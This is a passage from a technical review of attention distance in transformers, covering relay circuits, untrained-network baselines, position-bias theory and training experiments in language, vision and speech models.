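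Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, reliably follows chains of only about three lines. Jin and colleagues therefore added a LoRA, a small trained adjustment, at the input of layer 14. The LoRA has 65,537 parameters and acts on each token separately, so information can move between lines only through the model's original attention. Accuracy on 24-line chains rose from 15.5% to 99%.

To follow the computation, they trained classifiers to predict from the vectors at each line which chain it belongs to. The relay has reached a line when this works with at least 75% accuracy for that line and all earlier ones. They also measured how many lines up its own chain a line attends, counting only attention clearly stronger than that to the matching line of the other chain. These are the results for sixteen-line chains:

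| Layer | Furthest attention (lines back) | Advance of the relay (lines) | Line reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 17 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 18 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 19 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 21 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 22 | 7 | 3 | 16 |

The relay never advanced further in a layer than attention reached in that layer. This fits the idea that a line gets its chain from an earlier line where the chain is already present. The seven attention distances add up to 26 lines, but the relay advanced only 13. The last step might have been longer if the program had not ended at line 16.

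Attention distance grows with depth here, but the distances are small in tokens. With two chains and four tokens per assignment, seven lines back is roughly 56 tokens, which would be local in Oskin's census of Mistral-7B. Yet by layer 22, the last line carries information that depends on the first line of its chain, about 120 tokens back.

The longer connections appear to depend on short ones in earlier layers. Each line first reads from its parent, the line that defines the variable it refers to. Repeating this over several layers passes the names of more distant variables down the chain, and the model can use those names to find the lines where they occur. In Qwen3-8B with the LoRA, classifiers could decode names from three to seven lines back in layers 17 to 23, with nearer names becoming decodable first.

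The table shows what the layers can do after the LoRA makes a small change to the model. Without the LoRA, the relay stops at line four in layer 17, and only attention to the parent line clearly favours the right chain. The relay carries only the identity of the chain. In the unmodified model, the answer word stays at its original position until the final query copies it directly, around layer 32.

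### Cutting the short and the long reads

Jin and colleagues found that the relay needs these shortest connections, but only while it is moving. When they blocked attention to the parent line in layers 14 to 22 of Qwen3-8B, accuracy on chains of six, eight and twelve lines fell to between 48% and 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Blocking the same attention in layers 23 to 29 left accuracy at 98% or higher.

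Removing the eight heads that read furthest up the chain lowered accuracy on sixteen-line chains from 89% to 65%, whereas it was 90% after removing eight random heads from the same layers.

Removing a head takes away everything it does, so a more precise test blocks only the long connections. Jin and colleagues did this in Ouro-1.4B, which runs its 24 layers several times in a loop, again with a LoRA. When they blocked attention to lines two or more back, the longest chain the model could reliably follow after three loops fell from 17.8 to 9.4 lines. Blocking attention to the parent line stopped the relay completely. Long reads therefore make the relay faster, but it can progress without them.

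In programs with three chains, blocking the longer reads along a line's own chain reduced the limit from 12.7 to 7.6 lines, while blocking the longer reads to other chains reduced it only to 12.4. The effect was therefore not simply due to having less text to read.

Small transformers that Jin and colleagues trained from scratch behaved similarly. In 157 of 165 measured layer steps, the relay advanced no further than attention reached. One twelve-layer network never attended beyond the parent line, and its relay advanced exactly one line per layer for seven layers, which is the $L\times w$ rule with a window of one line.

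### Chains of one-token-back heads

In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) studied a head in Qwen2.5-1.5B that always reads the previous token. They used sequences made of repeated chunks, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a". The token after "c" depends on the chunk, so an ordinary induction head, which attends to tokens that followed "c" earlier, would often attend to the wrong one.

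Some induction heads in deeper layers learned to attend to successors from the right kind of chunk. To find out how, Saanum and colleagues removed the previous-token head in layer 13 and observed an induction head in layer 14. The induction head still attended mostly to successors, but it almost completely lost its preference for those from the right chunk. If the removed head had supplied only the identity of the previous token, the induction head should have had trouble finding successors at all.

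Saanum and colleagues conclude that heads like this one pass context forward one token at a time, much as stacked sliding windows do. If so, a head in layer 13 could have a connection distance of one token while transmitting information about a whole chunk. The experiment shows that the head's output contains information about the wider context, but not that a series of one-token-back heads brought it there. Other heads in the model read several tokens back at once and could have put the context into the previous token's vector. Another previous-token head might also have supplied the token's identity after the removal, which would explain why the induction head still found successors.

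### Attention compared with known dependencies

In natural text, no one knows exactly which earlier tokens a prediction should depend on. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, avoided this problem by training transformers to predict simulated time series. They chose which earlier values determine each new one, and at what delay, so they could compare the dependencies suggested by attention with the true ones.

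Attention recovered the true dependencies far more accurately in one-layer networks than in deep ones, where it revealed little about them. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to mixing. In the first layer, each vector represents one value at one time. After several layers, it combines many values, so a large attention weight on a position does not show which of those values the network uses. A dependency on a value ten steps back might appear as attention to a position two steps back whose vector already includes it.

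The deep networks had nevertheless learned the dependencies. Wang and colleagues recovered them with a gradient-based method, which traces the prediction back to the inputs through attention, the residual stream and the feed-forward layers. On nonlinear series and series with long delays, the method recovered the true dependencies more accurately from deep networks than from shallow ones. These series are much simpler than language, but they do contain dependencies, so a lack of them cannot explain why the deep networks' attention was uninformative.

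## Untrained networks as a baseline

An untrained network still has its random starting weights, so any pattern in its attention must come from the architecture, the causal mask or the initialisation (the rule for drawing those weights). Only a difference between the untrained and trained networks is evidence of learning.

The uniform expectation has a similar purpose, but it assumes that no position has an advantage over another. Some architectures break this assumption by design. ALiBi, for example, lowers each score by a fixed amount $m$ for every token of distance. If the random scores are otherwise close to zero, the weight at distance $k$ is proportional to $e^{-mk}$. The mean distance in a long text is then $1/(e^m-1)$ regardless of the text's length, which is about 1.5 tokens for $m=0.5$ and 255 tokens for $m=1/256$. Comparing a trained ALiBi model only with the uniform expectation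 would therefore wrongly attribute this built-in preference for nearby text to training.

### Why untrained attention is almost uniform

In an ordinary transformer without such a penalty, attention starts out nearly uniform because the scores are small. GPT-2's starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. Each token's vector has 768 entries, which normalisation scales to a variance of about 1, so the entries of the queries and keys have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{768}\times0.02$, or 0.55. For a head whose queries and keys have 64 entries, the standard deviation of the scaled score is then

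$$\frac{\sqrt{64}\times0.55^2}{\sqrt{64}}\approx0.31$$

A token whose score is one standard deviation above the average gets only 1.36 times the weight of a token with an average score. For a query at position 1,000, uniform attention would give each token 0.1% of the weight, and even the largest of the 1,000 weights is typically below 0.3%.

In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested how well uniform attention approximates an untrained network's attention by replacing that attention with an average over all permitted tokens. Through 12 layers, the vectors of different tokens became similar at almost the same rate in both versions of the network.

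The mean distance can match the value expected from uniform attention even when the attention weights are uneven. Initializing the network with larger parameters would make some tokens receive more attention, but these tokens would be at random distances. The mean over many queries would therefore hardly change, although the entropy would fall.

Rotary encoding does not change this starting point, as Chowdhury (2026) shows with a short proof in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*. Rotating a random vector that has no preferred direction produces another such vector, so a random query and key have the same score distribution at every offset. An untrained transformer with rotary encoding should therefore have a flat distance profile, at about 256 tokens in every layer for a 1,024-token text.

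Maximum distance, by contrast, is almost guaranteed to increase with training, so an increase is weak evidence of long-range processing. With a minimum weight of 0.01, only queries with few preceding tokens have any connections in an untrained network, which limits the longest connection to a few hundred tokens in a network like GPT-2. A trained network can exceed that limit as soon as one head puts 2% of its attention on the first token of a long text.

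### Whether training shortens or lengthens the distance

When attention starts out uniform, training often makes it more local. In Oskin's census, distant tokens received about half the share of Mistral-7B's attention that they would under uniform attention. If Mistral-7B's attention started out nearly uniform, as its architecture suggests, training moved much of it to closer tokens.

Including attention sinks in the average can make a head's mean attention distance increase with training instead of decrease. A head that learns to put 80% of its weight on the first token and the rest on the query's own token has a mean distance 80% of the way back to the start, compared with halfway under uniform attention. If the first token is excluded, the head's mean distance is zero.

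For Pointer, by contrast, Li reports that the average hops were short in the untrained network and longer after training, and concludes that training develops long-range connections. Small differences in score affect the two architectures differently. Suppose every token has a score of 0 except the previous one, which has 0.01. Softmax gives the previous token about 1% more weight than any other, which barely changes the mean distance. Pointer takes only the highest-scoring token, so it would select the previous token every time. A slight built-in preference for nearby tokens could therefore make an untrained Pointer network strongly local but leave an untrained transformer's attention almost uniform.

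This may explain the short untrained hops, but Li leaves out some details of the comparison. The trained network in the hop analysis had a training loss of 4.74, well above the losses in the copying task, so it probably comes from a separate run. Li does not describe that run's data or say whether the untrained figures come from the same network before training.

### Accumulated reach before training

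Parts of the text can have unequal influence on the output even when the distance profile is flat. For example, in the first layer of a network with uniform causal attention, the last token of a 1,025-token text attends to tokens that are on average 512 positions back, halfway to the start. In the second layer, the tokens it attends to already carry information from, on average, halfway between their own positions and the start, so the information reaching the last token comes from an average of 768 positions back. After three layers the average is 896, although the last token's attention distance is 512 in each layer.

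Rollout keeps half of each token's existing content at every layer, which slows this drift but does not stop it. The average source is then 256 tokens back after one layer, 448 after two and about 992 after twelve. A rollout-based profile would rise steadily with depth even in an untrained network, and could easily be mistaken for local-to-global processing.

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that the drift towards the start does not require uniform attention. They multiplied the attention matrices of successive layers, as rollout does, but left out the identity matrix for the residual stream. In a three-token text with uniform attention, the first token's share of the third token is 33% after one layer, 61% after two and 79% after three. This share grows because the first token keeps its whole share in every layer, while each later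 token passes part of its share to earlier ones.

Let $P^{(t)}_{i,j}$ be the share of token $i$ that comes from token $j$ after $t$ steps. The theorem for the causal mask is

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}P^{(t)}_{i,1}=1,\qquad P^{(t)}_{i,j}\le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\varepsilon\bigr)^t\quad\text{for }1<j\le i$$

where $C$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants between 0 and 1. The share of every token except the first shrinks exponentially with depth, and the bound is tighter for later tokens.

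The proof assumes that the query and key matrices stay within a fixed size at every depth and that the product of the value matrices does too. Under these conditions, softmax gives every permitted token at least some minimum weight, so every path to the first token keeps a nonzero weight. Training can change how quickly influence shifts to the first token, but it can't prevent the shift. A sliding window only slows the shift, at a rate that depends on how many windows fit into the text. If all tokens can attend to a prefix of $K$ tokens, influence concentrates on the prefix as a whole, and each of its tokens keeps a share.

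The theorem describes attention-only networks with one head per layer and no residual stream, as their depth goes to infinity. Trained language models behave differently in that the end of the text usually has a strong influence as well. Wu and colleagues left this discrepancy as an open problem.

### Adding the residual stream

The residual stream accounts for much of the discrepancy, according to Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, a paper first released in February 2026. They describe layer $t$ by the matrix

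$$R^{(t)}=(1-\lambda_t)I+\lambda_tA^{(t)}$$

where $A^{(t)}$ represents attention and $\lambda_t$ is the share of the result that comes from attention instead of the residual stream. Rollout fixes this share at one half. Herasimchyk and colleagues let it vary by layer.

They proved that the causal mask moves influence towards the start of the sequence, while a stronger residual stream and any position encoding that favours recent tokens move it towards the end. The proofs assume that later queries generally attend to later positions than earlier queries do. This assumption held almost exactly for the averaged attention patterns of the models they tested.

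At infinite depth, all influence still collapses onto the first token if the sum of all the $\lambda_t$ is infinite, as it is with rollout's constant one half. If the sum is finite, later tokens keep some of their own content. With $\lambda_t=1/t^2$, for example, the sum never exceeds 1.65. The theorem requires modified versions of the earlier size limits on the weight matrices, plus a limit on the position encoding. It does not determine what happens in a 36-layer model, where the sum is always finite.

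Herasimchyk and colleagues therefore tested the theory on trained models of between 3 and 176 billion parameters. They estimated $\lambda_t$ from the lengths of the residual vector before attention, the residual vector after attention, and attention's output. If these lengths are 10, 10.2 and 1, $\lambda_t$ is (10.2 + 1 − 10) / (2 × 10.2), or about 0.06, far below one half. They compared each position's predicted influence with the gradient of the model's top prediction, which measures how much that prediction's probability changes when the position's input changes slightly.

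The error was the average distance influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, it averaged 0.62 without a residual stream, 0.60 with the residual stream's share fixed at one half, and 0.09 with the measured shares. In a 256-token text, 0.62 is about 158 tokens and 0.09 is about 23.

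The predictions for the ALiBi models used only the mask and the fixed distance penalties, yet their error on one corpus was just 0.02 to 0.15. Much of the average influence profile in these models therefore doesn't require learned attention patterns. But the values of $\lambda_t$ came from the trained models, and the predictions for rotary models also used their learned attention patterns, so the fit doesn't show how an untrained network would behave.

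### A position bias measured before training

Chowdhury made that measurement in networks with random weights. The theory behind it assumes uniform attention and a constant $\lambda$, and gives the influence on the last token of the token at relative position $x$, where 0 is the start of the text and 1 the end. For a network with $H$ layers, it is

$$\rho(x)=(1-\lambda)^H\,\delta(1-x)+\sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}(1-\lambda)^{H-r}\lambda^r\,\frac{(\ln\frac1x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}$$

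The first term is a spike at the last token, which keeps part of its own content through the residual stream. In the sum, $r$ is the number of layers in which information moves through attention. With three layers and $\lambda=0.5$, the spike holds 12.5% of the influence. The density elsewhere is 3.4 near the start ($x=0.01$), 0.67 in the middle and 0.42 at $x=0.9$.

The size of the spike depends heavily on $\lambda$. With 24 layers, the last token keeps 29% of the influence if $\lambda$ is 0.05, but less than a ten-millionth if $\lambda$ is 0.5.

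Chowdhury describes this profile as a U with a dead zone in the middle, and connects it with the "lost in the middle" effect, in which language models make less use of information from the middle of a long text. The formula only partly fits that description, because influence keeps falling until just before the end. The second-to-last token has the least influence, and only the last token has an advantage. The trained models that Chowdhury discusses, however, make better use of information from the whole last stretch of the prompt than from the middle.

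Predicted and measured influence had a rank correlation of 0.99 in an untrained Qwen2-0.5B with 24 layers and 2,048 tokens. Removing the rotary encoding made almost no difference.

Chowdhury then measured the trained version of the model on 200 texts. The curve kept its overall U shape but gained sharp local spikes. To find their source, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators. The trained model's curve spiked at the joins while the untrained model's stayed smooth, so the response to document boundaries is learned. The U shape exists without training, but that doesn't prove that the trained model has it for the same reason, since learned sinks also strengthen the influence of the start. Chowdhury does not claim that this gradient measures how accurately a model retrieves information.

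### The first token as an outlier

Uniform attention also sets the first token apart by giving its output the highest variance. Li and colleagues treated the value vectors of an untrained network as uncorrelated, with the same variance $\sigma^2$. The output at position $i$ is then the average of $i$ value vectors, so its variance is $\sigma^2/i$. The first token has the full variance, the fourth has a quarter of it and the hundredth has 1%. Measurements in an untrained attention layer with 32 tokens matched the formula almost exactly.

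They trace attention sinks to this discrepancy and report that architectural changes that reduce it also affect the strength of the sinks. The distance profile of an untrained network does not show the discrepancy because the attention weights are uniform, so a network can have a flat profile and still start training with a first token that is easy to distinguish from the others.

Averaging also makes tokens more alike. If each layer only averages, without a residual stream or feed-forward layers, Li and colleagues estimate the mean cosine similarity between tokens in a text of $T$ tokens after $L$ layers as

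$$1-\frac{1}{L^2}\left(1-\frac1T\right)$$

For a long text this is 0.89 after three layers and 0.99 after twelve. A residual stream preserves more of the differences between tokens. The more alike tokens become, the more alike their keys become, which should make attention in an untrained network even more uniform in the deep layers than in the shallow ones.

Feed-forward layers make the representations of different texts more similar. In the full untrained network with 12 layers, the last tokens of unrelated random sequences had an average similarity of 0.46, compared with 0.25 without attention and almost zero without feed-forward layers. As a result, the network predicted a few tokens far more often than chance, and which ones depended on the random seed. The most frequently predicted token made up between 2.6% and 6.75% of predictions in a small GPT-2-type network but less than 0.1% in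 a LLaMA-type network of the same size, so an untrained network of one design is a poor baseline for another.

### Trained and random rollout profiles

Biccari and colleagues compared trained and random networks in July 2026, using rollout. Their age-prediction networks used data from about 16,000 people, with 72 metabolic and clinical measurements per person and one token per measurement. The networks were small, with 3 to 20 layers, four heads per layer and 64-entry vectors. Each result is an average over three random seeds.

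They averaged the rows of the rollout matrix to get each measurement's share of the total, and they call these shares the propagation profile. They compared profiles by $\ell^1$ distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, which is 0 for identical profiles and 2 for profiles with no overlap.

| Comparison | $\ell^1$ distance, depths 3 to 20 |
|---|---|
| Trained and random networks | 0.13–0.16 |
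| Trained networks and a uniform profile | 0.13–0.16 |
| Random networks and a uniform profile | 0.018 |

A distance of 0.15 means that 7.5% of the total share falls on different measurements. Training therefore changed the profile consistently but slightly, while random networks stayed within about 1% of uniform.

The random profiles did not drift towards the first token because these networks have no causal mask. When every token can attend evenly to every other, each layer returns a uniform mixture, and adding more layers leaves it uniform.

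The nine depths provide fewer than nine independent tests of the random baseline. Random networks with 11 or more layers are all the same distance from uniform, to six decimal places. Once all rows of a rollout matrix are alike, further layers cannot change them, so the lowest layers determine the profile. Networks of different depths that start from the same seed probably share the weights of those layers.

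These results don't measure distance in tokens, since the 72 measurements have no natural order and the networks had no position encoding. They are also weak evidence of what the networks use to make predictions. Over all 72 measurements, the rollout ranking had almost no correlation with a gradient-based ranking of each measurement's effect on the prediction, although the two rankings often shared some of their top six. Biccari and colleagues state that finding out whether the learned profile matters for prediction would require tests that intervene on the network.

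### Attention distance from two starting points

An earlier study, Takagi's *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality* (2022), did track distance in tokens. Takagi trained two versions of GPT-2 to control simulated robots from recorded movements, one starting from weights trained on text and the other from random weights. Each had 12 layers with one attention head per layer. The input at every time step was three tokens: the reward still to be earned, the robot's state and its action.

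Takagi calculated each layer's attention distance before and after four rounds of training on the robot data, and recorded the absolute difference. In the version trained on text, distances barely changed except in layer 1 (and layer 2 for one of the three robots). In the random version, they changed a lot, especially in layers 3 to 10.

Takagi concluded that training on language had taught the network a way of using context that also helped with robot tasks. In support of this, replacing a single randomly initialized layer with one trained on text sped up learning on the hopping robot for every layer except layer 1, whose attention distance had changed most.

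Other explanations are possible. The weights of the version trained on text also changed little overall, which may be why its distances stayed the same. The absolute difference doesn't show whether distances rose or fell. In robot training, the networks received only one time step (three tokens) at a time, but distances were measured over 20 steps (60 tokens), so most of the measured connections were longer than any the networks had used in that training. Most results come from one random seed, with a second as a check.

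The design still has an advantage over many later comparisons, because Takagi measured each network against its own starting weights. Comparing a network with its language-trained start shows what the new task changed, rather than what learning as a whole contributed, which a comparison with a random start would show.

### What a good baseline needs

Comparing a trained network with a single untrained one gives weak evidence. If training had no effect on distance, a trained network compared with $k$ untrained ones would still have the longest distance with probability $1/(k+1)$, which is 50% for one untrained network and 5% for nineteen. Measuring nineteen untrained networks takes little compute because none of them has to be trained. Repeating the training run takes far more, but it is the only way to find out how much the learned profile varies.

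Both networks should also process the same texts, with the same query positions. If the trained network processes longer texts than the untrained one, its connection distances will probably be longer regardless of what it has learned.

A sink rule that excludes every token with more than 5% of the attention removes the main sinks of a trained network but almost nothing in an untrained one, so the comparison would cover different tokens. One solution is to identify the sinks in the trained network and exclude the same positions in both. Another is to report the results with and without sinks.

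The best untrained baseline for a network is the same network before training. Li and colleagues trained four networks from different seeds on the same data in the same order, then compared which entries of the output vector were unusually large. On this test, each trained network resembled its own untrained version, and none of the mismatched pairs they tested showed a significant resemblance. The correlation was weak and concerned outputs, not attention distance, but it suggests that a baseline from another seed mixes the effect of training with differences that existed before training. If the original weights are lost, the new ones should at least come from the same initialisation rule.

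Checkpoints saved during training show changes that comparing only the untrained and final networks would miss. For example, a head might first learn to read the previous token and later develop an attention sink. Its mean distance would fall and then rise, and if it ended near its initial value, the head would look in that comparison as if it had learned nothing.

### Networks that keep their random attention

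Even a well-designed baseline shows only that training changed a profile, not whether the network needs the change. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* by stopping parts of attention from learning.

The Frozen-QK design keeps the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trains everything else. In MixiT, each layer mixes tokens with a fixed random matrix that does not depend on the text, so its attention distances are the same before and after training.

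| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Classifying reviews as positive or negative | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Retrieving the value paired with a key | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Following a chain of repeated tokens | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 16.1 | 21.5 | 41.7 |

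MixiT did as well as a standard transformer on the first three tasks. A network can therefore perform well with the same distance profile as the untrained baseline, because its other parts can learn to use whatever mixture of tokens they receive. In the tasks MixiT failed, the right token to read depends on the content of the text. In the retrieval task, the key and its value can be anywhere among up to 30 pairs, and a fixed matrix cannot adjust to their position.

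Frozen-QK managed these tasks too, and came much closer to the standard transformer on ordinary text. Its query and key matrices stay random, but the vectors they multiply change as the embeddings and other layers learn, so the attention scores change too. Dong and colleagues found induction heads in the trained network. The attention distance of a Frozen-QK layer can therefore differ from its untrained baseline even though its query and key matrices never change. Similarly, in a standard transformer, a change in layer 10's attention distance may result from what layers 0 to 9 have learned to write into the residual stream.

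## Training experiments that change the distance profile

If depth alone determined a layer's range, networks with the same number of layers would have similar distance profiles regardless of their training. Researchers can test this by changing one part of the design or training and measuring the distances again.

### Fewer, wider heads in the shallow layers

A layer normally divides the entries of each vector evenly among its heads. With 768 entries and 12 heads, each head gets 64. In the Prism Transformer, which Aggarwal introduced in June 2026, the shallow layers have fewer heads, so each head gets more entries. The smallest model has three heads of 256 entries in layers 0 and 1, and the number of heads then rises in steps to the usual 12. The weight matrices stay the same size, so the number of parameters and the amount of computation don't change.

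Aggarwal trained a Prism model and a uniform baseline at three sizes on web text, with a context of 1,024 tokens and three random seeds for each model.

| Parameters | Heads per layer, baseline | Heads per layer, Prism | Loss, baseline | Loss, Prism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 12 in all 12 layers | 3 in layers 0–1, 6 in 2–3, 8 in 4–5, 12 in 6–11 | 3.3748 | 3.3604 |
| 354 million | 16 in all 24 layers | 4 in layers 0–2, 8 in 3–5, 16 in 6–23 | 2.9944 | 2.9873 |
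| 757 million | 16 in all 24 layers | 6 in layers 0–2, 12 in 3–5, 16 in 6–23 | 2.8106 | 2.8022 |

At all three sizes, Prism's shallow layers attended more locally than the baseline's, and its middle layers attended further. The increase in distance was largest around the layer where Prism reaches its full number of heads, and the two profiles converged in the last layers. The differences in loss are small, equivalent to a perplexity 0.7% to 1.4% lower, but larger than the variation between seeds.

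The comparison is good evidence that the head schedule changed both the profile and the loss, but it doesn't establish that the change in distance caused the improvement. A wider head can match queries with keys more precisely, which could improve prediction by itself and also help the head single out nearby tokens. The shorter distances would then be a side effect. Aggarwal also presents the causal explanation as an interpretation.

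Aggarwal tested eight schedules on the smallest model, all with wide heads in the bottom layers and 12 narrow heads per layer at the top. None reverses this order or uses wide heads in every layer, so the gain might not depend on where the wide heads are. A direct test of the distance explanation would leave the heads unchanged and limit how far the shallow layers can attend.

Part of the increase in the middle layers could also come from stronger attention sinks. The average query in this analysis is at about position 768, so moving one percentage point of attention weight from neighbouring tokens to the first token adds almost 8 tokens to the mean distance.

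### Fixed and learned offsets

Adaptive attention span sets each head's range during training, but a learned range is not necessarily better than a preset one. A 2026 experiment compared learned and preset ranges in 21 small language models, each with 16 layers and 60 million parameters. Every token could attend to a local window and to earlier tokens at Fibonacci distances (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), and one number per layer stretched or compressed these distances.

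Changing this number linearly from layer to layer on a fixed schedule gave lower perplexity than using the same number in every layer. Learning the number for each layer did not beat the fixed schedule, and it made the models about five times slower to run. This result may reflect the training more than the best range for each layer, because gradient descent evidently missed a setting at least as good as the one it found.

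The fixed schedule helped about equally at every position in the text. If the benefit came from reading further back, it should have been greatest at late positions, which have the most distant text available. The schedule may instead help because different layers cover different offsets. Even the best of these sparse models had a perplexity about 26% higher than a model with full attention at the training length.

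### Contrastive and masked training of image transformers

The training objective can also change the profile, as experiments on image transformers showed before similar work on language models. An image transformer divides an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token, with no causal mask. Attention distance is the distance between patches, usually in pixels.

Two common ways to train these networks need no labels. In contrastive training, the network learns to produce similar vectors for two altered versions of the same image and different vectors for different images. In masked-image training, it learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image.

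*Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Geng et al., 2022) compared masked image modeling and contrastive learning with supervised training, using the same 12-layer ViT-B architecture for all three. The supervised and contrastive networks had local attention in the lower layers and global attention in the higher ones. In the masked-image network, every layer had both local and global heads, and the average attention distance became slightly shorter with depth.

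The difference probably reflects what each task requires. Neighbouring patches are often enough to fill a gap in an image. In *SemanticMIM*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe copying from these patches as a shortcut that limits how much of the image the network uses. Matching two versions of an image, by contrast, depends on features of the whole image.

Xie and colleagues also varied how much of the image they hid and the size of the hidden areas. When hidden pixels were on average 10 to 20 pixels from the nearest visible one, attention distances were short and the networks performed best after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). The distance profile therefore depends on how hard the reconstruction is as well as on the type of training.

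Later studies confirm a difference between the two methods, but not a strict reversal. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found much longer distances with contrastive training, especially in the later layers. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared six training methods. All six networks had many global heads in the first layers and shorter distances around layers 3 to 6. Distances then rose in the supervised and contrastive networks but stayed lower in the masked-image ones.

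Even the contrastive profile starts broad, much like those of several language models, so it is not simply local-to-global. The objective may not explain every difference between these networks, because some of them were also trained on different data. One, for example, learned from images with captions.

Changing the masked-image method can also lengthen the distances. Attention distance stayed at around 100 pixels in all layers with the method proposed in *Keypoint Aware Masked Image Modelling* (2024). With SimMIM, the masked-image method that Xie and colleagues studied, it started high and fell to about 64 pixels, and with MoCo, a contrastive method, it ended at 118 pixels.

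In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size, uniform attention has a mean distance of about 117 pixels. If the images were that size, MoCo's last layer attended no further on average than uniform attention would.

Long distances in these layers can also have a simple geometric cause. Park and colleagues found that in the later layers of the contrastive network, tokens in different parts of the image had almost identical attention patterns, all following the shape of the same object. Many of these tokens are far from that object, so their attention distances are long. If every token attended only to the centre of a 224-pixel image, the mean distance would be about 86 pixels.

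Park and colleagues also tested the effect of distance more directly by restricting attention to nearby patches. This restriction lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the network's outputs, but raised accuracy when they fine-tuned the whole network.

### Adding layers during training

Two networks with the same final architecture and training objective can have different distance profiles. In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) trained a 24-layer masked-image network (MAE) in two ways. The baseline had all its layers from the start. The other network began with four layers, and at five points during training the researchers copied its last four layers and added the copies to the end of the network.

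In the grown network, attention distance rose and fell in a four-layer cycle. The first layer of each group attended broadly and the third most locally, while the baseline had no regular pattern. Copying could have started the cycle, because each new group began with the same weights as the group below it. The cycle persisted through 500,000 training steps, although copying ended within the first 50,000 and the copied weights gradually became less alike.

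The effect was different in DINOv3, which learns by matching the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself. In the baseline, attention distance was shortest around layer 11. In the grown networks, it was shortest in layers 3 to 6 and had already increased by layer 11.

Growing also improved performance. For MAE, the accuracy of a linear classifier rose from 60.3% to 63.6%, with about 20% less training computation. As with Prism, the method changed more than distance, so the better results don't show that the cyclic profile is useful. The repeated tests for each network used different random seeds for the classifier but did not retrain the network.

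### Speech recognition

In speech recognition, Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Usefulness of Self-Attention for Automatic Speech Recognition with Transformers*, found nearly the opposite of local-to-global processing. They studied a 12-layer encoder, the part of the network that processes the sound, trained on 81 hours of read speech. For a recording with $n$ positions, they measured how close attention stays to each query's own position:

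$$D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j\alpha_{i,j}\,|i-j|}{\max_j|i-j|}\right)$$

Diagonality measures how close attention stays to each position. It is 1 if every position attends only to itself, and it falls as attention moves further away. For uniform attention over a long recording, it is $5/4-\ln 2$, or about 0.557. In the trained encoder, it rose from 0.575 in the lowest layer to 0.925 in the highest, though not with every layer. Attention was therefore close to uniform in the lowest layer and strongly local in the highest.

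Attention also mattered little in the top two layers. Zhang and colleagues trained other encoders that replaced these layers with feed-forward layers, which cannot move information between positions. The character error rate was 3.6%, compared with 3.5% for the original design. On telephone conversations, the word error rate fell from 9.0% to 8.9%. Replacing the top three layers raised these error rates to 3.8% and 9.5%.

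Zhang and colleagues suggest that the lower layers had already collected enough context. Speech sounds also follow the same order as the text, so the upper layers can attend to one short stretch of sound at a time. These layers attend over short distances, but the vectors they process already contain information from distant positions.

Other speech networks have different profiles. In a 17-layer encoder described in *Aligner-Encoders* (2025), one head attended close to its own position in layer 4 but broadly in layer 13. In layers 14 and 15, all heads moved information from the sounds to the positions where the network outputs the corresponding text. The encoder has to match sounds with text itself, and it does so in these deep layers, which is why the long connections appear there. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the separate decoder can do this matching.

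Diagonality also needs to be compared with the value expected from uniform attention. *Disentangled Global-Local Feature Learning with E-Branchformer for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports values of 0.556 to 0.558 across the layers of a Conformer, a network that combines attention with convolution, and interprets them as a sign of local attention. Uniform attention would give almost exactly the same values. The E-Branchformer, which processes nearby sounds in a separate convolutional branch, had values of 0.510 to 0.525. Its attention did reach further than the Conformer's, but the Conformer's average distance was not short to begin with.

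### Long-context training on agent transcripts

Further training can also change attention distances in an existing language model. In *ACC* (May 2026), Su, Fang and colleagues took transcripts of AI agents searching the web, repairing software or querying databases. They combined the material from each transcript, such as web pages or tables, into one long text and shuffled its parts. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to answer the agent's original question from this text without tools. The 10,802 examples ranged from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens.

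The model improved on two tests of long texts. Its score rose from 50.2 to 68.3 on MRCR, which requires keeping track of references across a long conversation, and from 69.9 to 77.5 on GraphWalks, which requires following connections in a large network.

To compare attention before and after training, Su and colleagues divided the distances in each text into 32 equal ranges. They examined the three layers whose attention had changed most on each test. These were layers 30, 36 and 42 in GraphWalks and a different set, layers 15, 17 and 45, in MRCR. In GraphWalks, the layers gave more attention to both near and far tokens. In MRCR, attention increased mainly at near distances, and the long-range pattern changed little.

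In this analysis, "near" covers distances of up to 2,000 tokens in a text of 64,000, which would include almost every connection in Oskin's census of Mistral-7B. The furthest range includes connections to the first token. If a sink there holds half of the attention, it alone raises the average weight in that range to about 32 times what uniform attention would give. Even a modest change in the sink could therefore look like a change in long-range reading.

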